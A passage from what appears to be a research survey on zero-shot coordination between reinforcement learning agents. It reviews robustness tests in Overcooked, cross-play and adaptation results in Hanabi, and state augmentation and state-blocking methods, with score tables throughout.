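| Agent | The agent is in the partner's way | Move aside |
| Agent with memory | The partner never moves | Take over the partner's work |
| Agent with memory | The partner acts at random | Take over the partner's work |

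Each test starts from an arranged position, so the agent has not seen its partner act beforehand. On the memory tests, a recurrent agent must therefore learn about its partner and act on what it learns within the time limit.

### The agents and their training partners

Knott and colleagues developed the method on the kitchens designed by Carroll and colleagues. They designed four new layouts and wrote a test suite for them to avoid tailoring the tests to the original kitchens. Bottleneck has a narrow corridor that fits only one cook, and Room is a large open space. In Center Objects, the best route runs through the middle, which usually has room for one cook. In Center Pots, the pots are easy to reach but the other objects are harder.

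All the trained agents were recurrent and learned by proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that limits how much each update changes the policy. For every training condition, Knott and colleagues ran PPO from five random seeds, then scored each agent on 50 attempts per test. They tested each agent on the same layout it had trained on.

Two kinds of agent stood in for people as training partners. One kind, imitation agents, learned by behaviour cloning, which trains a network to predict a human player's next action from the current state. Paid online players provided the data, about 30 two-player games per layout. Members of an imitation population learned from the same games and differed only in their random seeds.

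The other partners were hand-written planning programs, which Knott and colleagues call Theory of Mind agents, after the ability to reason about what others are thinking. At each step, a planner lists the jobs to be done, chooses one, then chooses a movement towards it. Adjustable settings control how many jobs ahead it looks, how readily it gives way in a collision, and how often it pauses. Some reinforcement learning agents trained with a single partner, and others with a population of imitation agents, planners or both.

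Knott and colleagues also measured each agent's average reward with 20 held-out partners (ten imitation agents and ten planners). They called this the validation reward and used it as a baseline for judging whether the tests gave new information.

### What raised the scores

None of the trained agents scored above 65% on the tests. The intervention that helped most consistently was varying the kitchen's starting state, by letting training episodes begin from states in recorded human games instead of always with empty counters. Knott and colleagues found that this raised scores for nearly every combination of test category and training partner. The validation reward stayed level or fell, so it did not reflect the improvement.

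Their likely explanation is that an agent that has found a rewarding routine has little incentive to explore other situations, so a different partner can lead it into one it has never encountered. They had seen agents fail because someone had left irrelevant dishes on a counter. Gessler and colleagues later traced most cross-play failures in Overcooked to the same lack of state coverage, as discussed in a later section.

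In the conference abstract of the same study, Knott and colleagues report that varied starts notably raised scores on the memory tests as well as the state tests. This casts some doubt on the idea that the memory tests measure partner inference, because varied starts add new kitchen situations but no new kinds of partner. Passing a memory test may depend partly on being able to carry on from an unfamiliar position. An agent that can't rely on the usual opening may also learn to watch its partner more closely, and the experiment does not separate the two explanations.

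Training with a population of 20 imitation agents instead of one improved the scores in every category and the validation reward. A population of planners usually had no effect or made the results worse. Knott and colleagues suggest that the planners differed so much that the learning problem became too hard, and that a larger network or longer training might have solved it. But every measure slowly improved as they enlarged the planner population to as many as 500 members, which would be unexpected if variety were the only obstacle.

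A mixed population of ten imitation agents and ten planners did about as well on the tests as 20 imitation agents, and earned a clearly higher validation reward. The gain in reward came entirely from the Bottleneck layout, and probably occurred because the held-out partners were the same kind of mixture. The mixed group did slightly better on agent robustness and slightly worse on the memory tests, but Knott and colleagues had no explanation for these differences.

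Neither kind of population gave the agents much practice with a partner who has left. The imitation agents all copied the same players. The planners fitted to human play paused with an average probability of about 0.6 per step, and Knott and colleagues kept the hand-picked planners within 0.2 of the fitted values. At a rate of 0.6, ten idle steps in a row happen about 0.6% of the time, and the planner always resumes work eventually. An agent that learned accurately from such partners would expect a motionless cook to move soon. Its best response in training could therefore be to wait, which is the wrong response in the test.

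### A planner with almost no memory

To check that the tests were reasonable, Knott and colleagues ran them on one of their own planners, with settings chosen to make it as capable as possible. They expected it to do well on the first two categories and badly on the memory tests, because it chooses actions from the current state. It uses the past only to take random actions when it has been stuck for some time, and they did not expect this to help much.

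The planner, which had almost no memory, scored 86% on state robustness, 95% on agent robustness and 75% on the memory tests. It scored higher than the recurrent agents on all three, even on the tests meant to require memory.

Knott and colleagues also tested two weaker programs. One was a planner whose settings they had fitted to human play, and the other was the best imitation agent for each layout:

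| Agent | State | Agent | Agent with memory | Validation reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner with its most capable settings | 86% | 95% | 75% | not reported |
| Planner fitted to human play | 81% | 74% | 53% | 77.7 |
| Best imitation agent | 21% | 45% | 29% | 71.8 |

The imitation agents are memoryless too, so three kinds of agent could hardly remember anything, yet their scores on the memory tests ranged from 29% to 75%. General competence explains this range better than memory does. Even the gap between the two planners may have little to do with judging partners, since the fitted planner pauses at more than half of all steps and the tests have a time limit.

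The last column supports the case for testing. The fitted planner and the imitation agents earned similar average rewards, but one passed the state tests about four times as often as the other.

#### Taking over without identifying the partner

An agent can pass the memory tests without using memory, because it only has to do the work its partner is not doing, and that work is visible. For example, a policy that always does the most urgent job will collect a soup that is ready, without inferring whether the partner has paused, left or started behaving erratically. If the partner stays idle, the unfinished jobs remain visible at every step, and the agent completes them one after another.

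The shortcut works particularly well when the kitchen allows only one recipe. *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (2026) points out that the standard layouts with only onions reduce uncertainty about the partner to "a purely spatial problem", because the agent knows which dish its partner is making and is unsure only where the partner will go next. Knott and colleagues' kitchens also had only onions. The 2026 study instead uses a ring-shaped kitchen with onions and tomatoes, where all three recipes need both ingredients and the cooks can't see each other from opposite sides. An agent has to work out which recipe its partner is making from the pot's contents and the dispenser the partner visits.

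A policy that always does the next job wastes effort only when its partner is about to do the same job. The memory tests include no such partner, so they don't penalise an agent for taking over too readily. The agent robustness test in which both cooks hold the same object does, because the agent should leave the job to its partner, who is closer.

The planner did well in both categories, which suggests that the situations usually look different in a single frame. One of its settings shows how a program could tell them apart. With that setting on, the planner checks whether its partner is carrying a useful object or facing one within the partner's 180-degree field of view. If so, it assumes that the partner will finish the associated task and drops that task from its own list. Otherwise, the planner does the task itself. The rule fails when a partner holds a usable onion and never moves,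 because the planner keeps leaving the task to it. Such cases could account for some of the planner's failed tests if Knott and colleagues had this setting on.

A stricter memory test would use matched pairs. In both tests of a pair, the agent would watch its partner for 30 steps and then face an identical frame, with the partner standing beside a finished soup. In the first test, the partner has been working steadily and has just stopped, so the agent should leave the soup to it. In the second, the partner has not moved at all, so the agent should fetch the soup. A memoryless policy that goes for the soup with probability p would pass the first test with probability 1 − p and the second with probability p, so it would average 50% for any p. Only an agent that used the preceding steps could do better.

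The first half of each pair would be hard to write under Knott and colleagues' rules, because people may disagree about how long to wait for someone who has stopped. They kept only situations with an obvious answer, which made the scoring reliable but left out many situations where knowing the partner would change the answer. They acknowledge the problem of ambiguous cases and suggest accepting any of several reasonable responses, but that would make it even harder to detect whether an agent has identified its partner.

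#### What the trained agents' scores leave open

The planner's result shows that an agent can pass most of the memory tests without memory, but the recurrent agents may still have used theirs. Knott and colleagues used recurrent networks in every condition, with no memoryless version for comparison, so their results can't show whether recurrence raised or lowered the agents' scores. A later section covers studies that make this comparison.

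The trained agents' scores by category also appear only in charts. The text states the 65% ceiling and the direction of each effect, but exact figures are given only for the planners and imitation agents. The lack of exact figures matters because many of the differences between training methods were modest, and several reversed on individual layouts. On Center Pots, for example, varied starts lowered agent robustness for agents that trained with a planner.

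The suite has ten kinds of test, two of them about memory, so it samples a very small part of what a partner might do. In both memory tests the partner behaves the same way throughout, and neither test includes a partner who leaves and comes back or one who is merely slow. Knott and colleagues say that a perfect score would not mean that an agent is robust, and they call their conclusions about particular training methods preliminary. They expected that training agents to adapt during play would help most on the memory tests.

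### Later tests and newer agents

The state tests can be automated. *Towards Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Environmental State Perturbation* (2025) describes a method that goes through possible small changes to the Overcooked kitchen, estimates how much each would harm a trained agent, and combines the most harmful ones. This could find failures that human testers would not think of. But a single agent controls both cooks in these experiments, so they don't test how an agent handles unfamiliar partners.

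*Into the Minds of the Chefs* (Ruhdorfer, 2023), a master's thesis at the University of Stuttgart, adapted the hand-written suite to newer agents and two other kitchens, Asymmetric Advantages and Many Orders. Many Orders is a cramped kitchen with several recipes and with tomatoes as well as onions. The adapted suite has 15 tests in 112 versions. In the memory tests, a partner that stands still or acts at random may have empty hands or be holding an onion, a dish or a finished soup.

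All of Ruhdorfer's agents had an LSTM, but their training differed. Some learned by self-play. Others trained with a population whose members earned a bonus for playing differently from one another, a method called maximum entropy population-based training (MEP). A third group used hidden-utility self-play (HSP), which adds partners with strong preferences and was introduced in *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased*. Ruhdorfer also gave some agents an extra training task, such as predicting the partner's next action or current goal.

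The table gives the percentage of tests passed, averaged over five seeds. "MEP with prediction" is the version that predicted both goals and actions, and "HSP" is the model released by the method's developers.

| Agent | Asymmetric Advantages: state | agent | memory | Many Orders: state | agent | memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random actions | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 53.3 | 0.0 |
| Self-play | 26.7 | 35.3 | 34.0 | 10.8 | 57.0 | 39.9 |
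| MEP | 52.0 | 81.2 | 67.4 | 6.2 | 53.1 | 0.0 |
| MEP with prediction | 60.8 | 65.0 | 82.4 | 30.4 | 72.9 | 53.8 |
| HSP | 44.9 | 76.2 | 77.1 | 53.2 | 76.5 | 73.8 |

Several of these results are above 65%, but they can't be compared directly with Knott and colleagues' figures because the kitchens and tests are different. On Asymmetric Advantages, the agents that trained with populations did much better than self-play, and all eight of them did worse on the state tests than on the memory tests. They handled a misplaced object worse than a partner who did nothing, which again suggests that passing the memory tests depends less on memory than their name implies.

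On Many Orders, an agent that acts at random passes 53.3% of the agent robustness tests, presumably because many of them require it only to get out of the way. MEP's 53.1% is therefore no better than chance. Ruhdorfer lists no versions of the stepping-aside tests for Asymmetric Advantages, where the cooks never directly interact, so the "agent" columns for the two layouts measure different things.

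MEP's memory scores were 67.4% in one kitchen and zero in the other, with the same kind of network and training method. On Many Orders it also scored zero points when paired with a copy of itself, but averaged about 348 with the released HSP agent. It seems to have learned only part of the task and relied on its partner for the rest. An agent like that will fail with a motionless partner even if its hidden state perfectly encodes the partner's identity.

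Practice in predicting partners reliably raised memory-test scores for MEP but not for HSP, though it should have helped both if the tests depended mainly on understanding the partner. The HSP agent trained to predict goals passed 83.8% of the memory tests on Asymmetric Advantages but only 34.1% on Many Orders. Part of the difference between this agent and the released HSP model may be luck. When Ruhdorfer retrained ordinary HSP with a new population, its memory score on Many Orders was 63.7%, about ten points below the released version, and its state score was about 15 points lower. He concluded that the evidence did not show a general benefit from the prediction tasks on these tests.

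He also paired the agents with scripted partners for whole games, using the score to test whether they could take over a job their partner neglected. On Asymmetric Advantages, one script only puts onions in pots, while another also delivers finished soups. With the script in the first position, the self-play agent averaged 258.9 points with the partner that delivered and 0.6 with the one that did not. It had learned to fill pots and leave delivery to the other cook, and it kept doing so even when finished soups were waiting. The released HSP agent scored 357.8 and 352.5, so it did almost as well with the partner that did not deliver. It could have done this by recognising what kind of partner it had, but always delivering any soup left in a pot would have worked too.

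## Hanabi agents paired with partners from other training runs

In Hanabi, the meaning of a hint depends on the convention of the player who gives it, so an agent can't make up for an odd partner by doing the remaining work itself, as an Overcooked agent often can. Hu and colleagues found a clear example among the self-play agents in their Other-Play experiments. One agent hinted the fifth colour to tell its partner to discard the first card in its hand. An agent from another training run took the same hint as an instruction to play its second card.

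Suppose the fifth colour is yellow, the game has just begun, and the first agent sees that its partner can safely discard its first card. The agent hints "yellow" and expects that discard, which would recover the information token it just used. The partner plays its second card instead. Only 1s can be played at the start, and they make up 15 of the 50 cards, so a card chosen regardless of its value fails about 70% of the time. If the play fails, the team loses a life and doesn't get the token back. Two more failed plays end the game with a score of zero under the published rules, although each agent averages about 24 out of 25 with the partner it trained with.

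The mistake is a move that a partner from the first agent's own training run would hardly ever make. A person in the first agent's place would probably suspect that the partner was following a different convention. Both agents have recurrent networks that could carry this evidence forward to the next hint. But agents of this kind average only 2.52 points with partners from other training runs, so their memory can't be helping much.

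### Recurrent Q-learning and four training methods

Most of these Hanabi agents use R2D2 (Recurrent Replay Distributed Deep Q-Network), in which a recurrent network estimates Q(τ, a), the expected total reward if the agent makes move a after history τ. The history contains everything the agent has observed and done so far in the game, and an LSTM condenses it into a hidden state. The agent normally makes the move with the highest estimate, but during training it sometimes moves at random to explore.

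Many games run in parallel and fill a store of recorded play, the replay buffer. Training draws sequences from the buffer and adjusts the weights to reduce

[ r + γ maxₐ′ Q̄(τ′, a′) − Q(τ, a) ]²,

where r is the reward that followed the move, τ′ is the history at the next decision, and Q̄ is a slightly older copy of the network, which keeps the target steady.

In independent Q-learning (IQL), each player learns its own value estimates and treats the other player as part of the environment. Value decomposition networks (VDN) estimate the joint value of both players' moves as the sum of one estimate per player. Agents usually learn by self-play under either method, and neither discourages private conventions.

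Other-Play keeps self-play but relabels the game. Swapping the colours of a Hanabi deck changes nothing that matters, so in each training game each player sees the colours under its own random relabelling. The objective is

max_π E_φ [ J(π₁, φ(π₂)) ],

where φ(π₂) is the partner's policy under a random relabelling φ. If one player uses "yellow" to mean "discard your first card", its partner may see the hint as "red", and the convention already fails in training. A convention that treats all colours alike can survive, however. Hu and colleagues found an Other-Play agent that used any colour hint to mean "play your fifth card".

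*Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021) changed how an agent interprets earlier moves. An Off-Belief Learning (OBL) agent acts as if a fixed policy π₀ had made all the moves so far, and expects everyone to follow the policy it is learning, π₁, from now on. At level 1, π₀ plays at random. If a random player hints that a card is green, the card is green, but the hint gives no reason to think it is playable. The level-1 agent therefore learns no conventions, but it still learns to give useful hints because it expects its partner to act sensibly on them. At level 2, the level-1 policy replaces π₀, so a hint suggests that the partner had a reason to give it.

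In practice, a second network learns which hands the agent could be holding if π₀ had produced the history. The agent then learns the value of its moves on hands sampled from that network. Hu and colleagues prove that each π₀ leads to exactly one π₁ once the designer fixes how much randomness the policy keeps. Separate training runs should therefore produce the same agent, apart from errors in learning.

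### Scores within and across methods

In their Off-Belief Learning (OBL) experiments, Hu and colleagues paired agents with themselves, with other runs of the same method, and with three partners that the OBL agents had not encountered in training. Rank Bot and Color Bot are the rank-hinting and colour-hinting agents described earlier, and Clone Bot learned to imitate human players from games on an online board game site. The table gives average scores in two-player games. SAD (Simplified Action Decoder) is a self-play method that gives agents extra information during training. The SAD agents had a different mix of network designs, so their row is not directly comparable with the others.

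| Method | Self-play | Other runs | Rank Bot | Color Bot | Clone Bot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 | 7.29 | 0.18 | 0.83 |
| Other-Play | 24.14 | 21.77 | 22.81 | 4.05 | 8.55 |
| OBL, level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 10.83 | 13.21 | 13.56 |
| OBL, level 2 | 23.41 | 23.24 | 15.99 | 18.74 | 16.03 |
| OBL, level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 14.46 | 21.78 | 16.76 |

Other-Play agents average 21.77 with partners from other training runs but 4.05 with Color Bot. The first score alone would therefore overstate how well they coordinate with strangers. They score highly with Rank Bot, but Rank Bot is one of the five Other-Play agents, so that score isn't evidence that they coordinate well with strangers.

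The level-1 OBL agent earns nearly 21 points without conventions, and it knows both the colour and the rank of more than 60% of the cards it plays. Higher levels bring back inference from the partner's choices, which makes the agent more dependent on who its partner is. This inference mostly helps, but not with every partner. Between levels 2 and 4, the score rises by three points with Color Bot and falls by one and a half with Rank Bot.

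Cross-play scores also depend on details largely unrelated to the named method. In the Other-Play experiments, Hu and colleagues trained 12 agents of each kind, using four network designs. Adding Other-Play to SAD raised the average cross-play score from 2.52 to 15.32. Adding only a side task, in which the network predicts whether each card is playable, raised it to 17.65, and adding both raised it to 22.07. *Generalized Beliefs for Cooperative AI* (2022) reports 6.26 for its self-play agents and 16.88 for its Other-Play agents.

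People too did better with an Other-Play agent than with a self-play agent. Hu and colleagues asked 20 members of a board game club to play one game with each. The players averaged 15.75 points with the Other-Play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent, under scoring that let a team keep its points after losing all its lives. Teams lost all their lives in 45% of games with the Other-Play agent and 85% of games with the self-play agent.

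### How long retraining takes

None of these tests let an agent continue learning after it met its partner. Nekoei and colleagues allowed this and measured how quickly the scores improved. They collected a pool of agents trained with IQL, VDN, OBL, IQL with Other-Play, or VDN with Other-Play. All the agents had memory, in the form of an LSTM or a GRU with one or two recurrent layers of 256 or 512 units.

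Nekoei and colleagues picked one learner at random for each method and chose three sets of partners. Each partner had to be able to score well with somebody, since a player who moves at random would make a poor test. The sets differed in diversity, which they defined as

D = 1 − (1/(n² − n)) Σ_{i≠j} C_ij / 25,

where n is the number of partners and C_ij is the score when partners i and j play each other. D is 0 if every pair earns a perfect 25 and 1 if every pair scores nothing.

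During the test, every learner updated its weights by IQL, regardless of how it had trained before, while its partner stayed fixed. The study's comparison between "IQL" and "OBL" is therefore between two starting points for the same learning rule.

The main measure was adaptation regret. For learner i and partner j over T games, it is

R_T(i, j) = T C*ⱼ − E[ Σₜ₌₁ᵀ Cᵗ_ij ],

where Cᵗ_ij is the pair's score in game t and C*ⱼ is an upper bound on the score with that partner, which Nekoei and colleagues set at 25. Lower regret is better. The measure counts every point lost from the first game onwards, so it combines how well the learner starts with how fast it improves. If one learner scores 15 in each of 100 games, its regret is 1,000. If another scores 5 in the first 50 games and 25 in the last 50, its regret is also 1,000, although it has adapted completely and the first learner has not adapted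 at all. Nekoei and colleagues recognise that initial scores can dominate the measure, so they also plot the scores at several stages.

Learners needed millions of games to adapt to a partner from a different method or architecture. Tuning helped, especially running fewer games in parallel and using a slightly higher learning rate, but no method adapted well within a few thousand games. A person playing ten games a day would take more than five years to play 20,000 games.

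Surprisingly, plain IQL agents often adapted as quickly as OBL agents, even though OBL was the leading method for playing with unfamiliar partners from other runs. With the most diverse partners, both started at the same score. IQL was ahead after 20,000 games, and OBL overtook it only after 200,000. With the two less diverse sets, OBL was also behind after 20,000 games, but it had started much lower, so those scores do not show that it learned more slowly. OBL finished highest on average in the main comparison, partly because one of the partners was another OBL agent. Adding Other-Play to IQL or VDN made their results worse. Training an agent to be compatible with agents trained the same way evidently doesn't make it learn faster.

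All of this adaptation came from weight updates over millions of games, not from the hidden state. The agents were already using their recurrent memory in their first game with each partner, when their scores were often low. The memory did not produce useful adaptation within an episode, and adaptation regret measures only how fast the later weight updates made up for that.

### Why self-play doesn't teach an agent to identify its partner

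In self-play, an agent's only partner is itself. Its weights can hold the shared convention, so training doesn't reward it for working out who its partner is, just as with lever partners who always pull A. The hidden state may still help with other things, such as working out cards from earlier play, but this seems to matter little in Hanabi. As a later section describes, memoryless agents match recurrent ones when both play with the partners they trained with.

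Agents sometimes move at random to explore during self-play, so they do encounter some surprising moves. But an agent can't learn from an isolated random move what its partner's next hint will mean, so the best response is usually to carry on as before. An agent trained this way might well treat the misplayed card after the "yellow" hint as another random move and repeat the hint.

Under Other-Play, a recurrent agent could use its memory to infer the partner's colour labels, which are hidden and stay the same throughout a game. Treating all colours alike is easier. Once the policy does that, every relabelled partner behaves identically, so the agent has nothing left to identify. Other-Play agents in Hanabi consistently settle on rank hints to signal playable cards. Like the safe button in the lever game, this works without knowing which partner the agent has.

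OBL rules out partner identification by design. The agent attributes every past move to π₀, whoever made it, so it interprets a partner's moves the same way whether or not that partner has just misread a hint. Hu and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, noting that people adapt to each other and form conventions during a game. They write that doing the same with learned agents will require "fundamentally new methods".

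### Earlier evidence from agents without memory

Canaan, Togelius and colleagues (2020) ran a similar test in *Evaluating the Rainbow DQN Agent in Hanabi with Unseen Partners*. Rainbow is also a deep Q-learning method, but their version used a feedforward network. Its input included nothing about how the partner had played before the last action, so they did not expect it to identify its partner. They were interested in Rainbow because separate runs had tended to learn similar strategies, which they thought might be simple enough to suit other players.

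The observation held up in five self-play runs, which averaged between 18.6 and 19.1 across their pairings, with hardly any gap between self-play and cross-play. The same agents averaged only 3.7 to 4.7 with seven simple rule-based programs written by hand. Two of the programs lower these averages because they lose nearly every game with any partner, one by moving at random and the other by playing recklessly. Without these two, the Rainbow agents average 5.2 to 6.5, while the other five programs score between 10.2 and 17.2 when paired among themselves. How well runs of one method played together was again a poor guide to how well they played with partners from outside it.

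Canaan and colleagues also trained one Rainbow agent with all seven programs, drawing one at random for each game. It averaged 10.38 with them, almost the same as the programs' average when each played with itself, which shows that a Hanabi agent can get respectable scores with several different partners without remembering anything about them. The programs mostly act on the literal content of hints, so the agent has little to identify. Seven specialists, each trained with one program for as many steps as the mixed agent trained in total, averaged only 8.76 with their own partners. They had probably not finished learning, so the comparison doesn't show that one policy suits all seven programs as well as seven policies would. When Canaan and colleagues paired the mixed agent with a copy of itself, a partner it had not trained with, its score fell to 5.62.

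### A text-based agent and newer tests

The largest recent gain came from representing the game as text. In *A Generalist Hanabi Agent*, Sudhakar, Nekoei and colleagues (2025) kept recurrent Q-learning and ordinary self-play but replaced the usual string of bits with a written description of the hands, hints and tokens. In their agent, R3D2, a small pretrained language model encodes the text and an LSTM carries information between turns. The agent also takes each legal move as text and scores it by combining the encodings of the move and the game. An ordinary network has a fixed output for every move, so adding a player changes the outputs it needs. Because R3D2 scores moves from their text, it can play with two to five players and train on all of these games at once.

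Two-player R3D2 agents scored about as well with agents from other R3D2 runs as with themselves, which was new for Hanabi agents trained by plain self-play. They also did better than the other methods' agents when paired with agents trained by different methods, including IQL, Other-Play and OBL. Sudhakar and colleagues report the two-player scores only in charts. In games with three, four and five players, R3D2 agents stayed above 15 points both in self-play and with agents from other R3D2 runs. IQL and Other-Play agents scored higher in self-play but did badly with agents from other runs.

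A control agent that read the game as text but kept the fixed list of outputs had cross-play scores between those of the original R2D2 agent and R3D2, so the text input and the change to the outputs both seem to contribute to the improvement. Swapping two colours in a written description changes only a few words, so what the network learns about blue carries over easily to red. Sudhakar and colleagues suggest that R3D2 handles the game's symmetries in this way, whereas Other-Play requires someone to specify them.

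Sudhakar and colleagues also describe R3D2 as more flexible than OBL because it scores higher with R2D2 and Other-Play partners. But a fixed style that suits more partners would produce the same result, even if R3D2 never changed its play during a game. This seems the likelier explanation, since R3D2 was trained by self-play, and the original R2D2 agent already had an LSTM. The paper leaves adaptation over a few games to future work.

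Other recent studies use a wider range of partners. *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (2025) provides stand-ins for human players, built from more than 100,000 human games. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Evolving Games* (2025) tests each of its Hanabi agents with 40 partners that did not train for zero-shot coordination.

In *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026) tested whether runs from one piece of code can stand in for agents built by separate teams. They trained 22 versions of Other-Play that differed in programming details on Yokai, a cooperative game proposed as an alternative to Hanabi. The eleven versions that played well enough to keep were all recurrent. Their agents scored an average of 4.89 when paired with other runs of the same version and 4.85 when paired with different versions, so programming details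 made no measurable difference. Every agent used Other-Play, so the result does not extend to partners trained with other methods.

### What cross-play scores leave open

Cross-play can show that two conventions clash. The evidence is more direct when researchers also record how each agent responds to each hint, as Hu and colleagues did over 1,000 self-play games per agent. In Overcooked, a low cross-play score may also come from kitchen situations the agents never practised, as the next section explains. Cross-play cannot show whether better use of memory would have fixed the clash, because training gave none of the recurrent self-play, Other-Play or OBL agents a reason to learn that skill.

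The scores in the OBL table allow a rough estimate of how many points the skill might add. If half of an agent's partners were Rank Bot and half were Color Bot, an Other-Play agent would average 13.4 and a level-4 OBL agent 18.1. An agent that knew its partner from the first move could play like the Other-Play agent with Rank Bot and like the OBL agent with Color Bot, and would average 22.3, about four points more than the better of the two fixed policies. This estimate may be slightly too high, because the Other-Play agents' score with Rank Bot probably includes Rank Bot playing with itself.

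A real agent could gain only part of those four points because it would have to learn which kind of partner it had by playing. It would have to interpret the first few hints before knowing what they meant, and three misplayed cards would end the game. Measuring how much it could recover would require training a recurrent agent and a memoryless one with the same mixture of rank-based and colour-based partners, then testing both with held-out partners of each kind. The comparison would show that memory had recovered some of the points lost to clashing conventions only if the recurrent agent scored higher and the two networks were otherwise equally capable.

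## Separating unfamiliar situations from unfamiliar partners

A Hanabi agent that misplays a hint has usually misread its partner. An Overcooked agent that fails with a stranger may also have misread its partner, or the stranger may have left the kitchen in a state that never came up in the agent's training. The agent might do just as badly in that state with its usual partner. Remembering how the partner has behaved can correct a misreading, but it won't help an agent that doesn't know what to do about a plate on the wrong counter. That agent needs practice in a wider range of kitchen states, which can also help a memoryless policy.

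Gessler and colleagues noticed the problem when they played with the trained agents that Carroll and colleagues had put online. Even in Cramped Room, the simplest layout, a person could stop the agents from making progress by leaving plates on several counters. Some agents stood in a corner, and others kept picking up an onion and putting it down, although they could still perform every step needed for the next soup.

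In their account, a gap between self-play and cross-play scores can have three causes: training produced a weak policy, a good policy breaks down in unfamiliar states, or two good policies follow incompatible conventions. They call only the third a "true coordination challenge".

### The Button Game

To show how easily a breakdown in unfamiliar states can pass for a clash of conventions, Gessler and colleagues built a small game in which the players need no agreement. Alice sees a cat or a dog, and Bob has to guess which. Alice presses one of N buttons, numbered from 0, and one of 2N light bulbs comes on. If she presses button a, the number of the bulb is

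2a + p,

where p is 0 for a cat and 1 for a dog. Bob sees only the bulb. Both players gain 10 points if he guesses correctly and lose 10 if he does not. An even number always means a cat and an odd number a dog, so Bob can guess correctly with any Alice, whichever button she prefers.

Gessler and colleagues trained ten pairs of agents by independent Q-learning. The pairs succeeded in self-play but failed when Alice and Bob came from different pairs. Suppose one pair has settled on button 3, so its Bob has learned that bulb 6 means a cat and bulb 7 a dog. An Alice from another pair prefers button 0 and lights bulb 0 or 1. This Bob has rarely seen either bulb lit, so his guess is close to arbitrary. They also trained a Bob with an Alice who pressed buttons at random, and that Bob scored perfectly with every Alice.

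The ten pairs look like Hanabi agents with clashing conventions if judged only by their cross-play scores. Memory could not have helped them, because the game ends after one guess. Practice with all the bulbs solved the problem completely.

### Practice in states that other pairings produce

Gessler and colleagues then tested whether the same kind of practice would help in Overcooked. Knott and colleagues had already started training episodes from recorded human games. Here the starting states came from play between the agents themselves, by a procedure called state augmentation:

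1. Ten policies with different random seeds play together in every pairing.
2. Every tenth state from these games goes into a store.
3. Each policy trains in self-play, and each training episode starts from a state drawn at random from the store.
4. The procedure starts again with an empty store, for ten rounds in all.

In the first round the policies are untrained, so the stored states come from unskilled play. Later rounds supply states from increasingly competent policies paired with unfamiliar partners. Different policies play together only to generate states, and their weights stay fixed during those games, so a pair cannot develop a shared convention by learning from joint play.

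The comparison group was ten other agents trained by ordinary self-play for the same total number of steps. All 20 agents used feedforward networks and saw the whole kitchen. The table gives average scores over 500 episodes.

| Layout | Standard: self-play | Cross-play | Gap | State-augmented: self-play | Cross-play | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 2 | 259 | 255 | 4 |
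| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 0 | 277 | 276 | 1 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 118 | 269 | 198 | 71 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 61 | 200 | 193 | 8 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 104 | 184 | 140 | 44 |

In Cramped Room and Asymmetric Advantages, agents from separate training runs already played well together, so cross-play scores had little room to rise. Gessler and colleagues think this is because these kitchens allow few high-scoring strategies, so separate runs end up playing alike. The agents still weren't robust, since a person with a few plates could stop them in Cramped Room. In the other three kitchens, cross-play scores rose sharply.

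Results varied widely between pairings. In Counter Circuit, the standard agents' cross-play average of 59 has a standard deviation of 57. Some pairs did as well as agents playing with copies of themselves, while others delivered nothing. Forced Coordination showed the same pattern, with a few pairs averaging less than one delivery. State augmentation removed the complete failures in all three kitchens. It also reduced the standard deviation from 57 to 38 in Counter Circuit and from 70 to 21 in Forced Coordination.

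### The gap that remains

Gessler and colleagues write that state augmentation nearly closes the gap in all layouts. This is true of Forced Coordination, but gaps of 71 points in Coordination Ring and 44 points in Counter Circuit remain.

Part of the remaining gap comes from an improvement in self-play. In Coordination Ring, about half of the augmented agents scored much as the standard ones had with copies of themselves, while the others found a faster routine that scored around 300 points. The faster routine raised the self-play average from 214 to 269, which widened the gap without lowering scores with unfamiliar partners. But the cross-play average of 198 is also slightly below what the slower agents earned with copies of themselves, so mixed pairs were still losing some points.

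The experiment does not identify what they lost. The agents may still have met unfamiliar states, since the store held only a sample of each round's play. Their routines may also have fit together badly. Gessler and colleagues suspect that Coordination Ring has two equally good strategies. If these were, for example, opposite directions around the loop, a single frame would usually show which way the partner was heading, so agents might not need memory to resolve even this clash.

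The procedure also gave the augmented agents an advantage they would not have with a truly unfamiliar partner. Their practice states came from games among the same ten policies they later met in testing. All ten also took states from the same store, which may have led them to similar routines even though they never trained together. Testing them with an eleventh agent that had contributed no states would show how much this mattered, but the reported pairings are all within each group of ten.

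### State blocking

In state augmentation, the kitchen varies while the agent's training partner is always a copy of itself. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* varies the partner instead. The method trains a helper policy that loses reward for getting close to a chosen state of the game, such as one with a cook standing in a particular spot. The penalty is

α Σ 1 / (‖s − s̃‖ + ε),

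where s is the state just reached, s̃ is a blocked state, α sets the strength of the penalty and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The sum runs over the blocked states, usually just one. The helper knows which states are blocked and learns to cook soup by another route. The main agent, which the researchers use for all testing, plays half its training games with a copy of itself and half with the helper. It does not know what the helper is avoiding.

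Blocking an essential state, such as the one where a cook picks up a plate, would make the partner useless. The method therefore estimates how much each block lowers the helper's expected reward and gradually chooses the more damaging blocks less often. Training partners also make some random moves, and the main agent receives a prediction of its partner's next action.

The table compares these agents with plain self-play agents. The last column gives the cross-play scores when the researchers left out the helper but kept the random moves and the predictions.

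| Layout | Plain self-play: self-play | Cross-play | State blocking: self-play | Cross-play | Cross-play without the helper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counter Circuit | 158 | 32 | 246 | 168 | 38 |
| Coordination Ring | 287 | 41 | 333 | 316 | 98 |
| Cramped Room | 253 | 187 | 257 | 256 | 165 |
| Forced Coordination | 200 | 10 | 193 | 160 | 105 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 500 | 499 | 500 | 493 | 226 |

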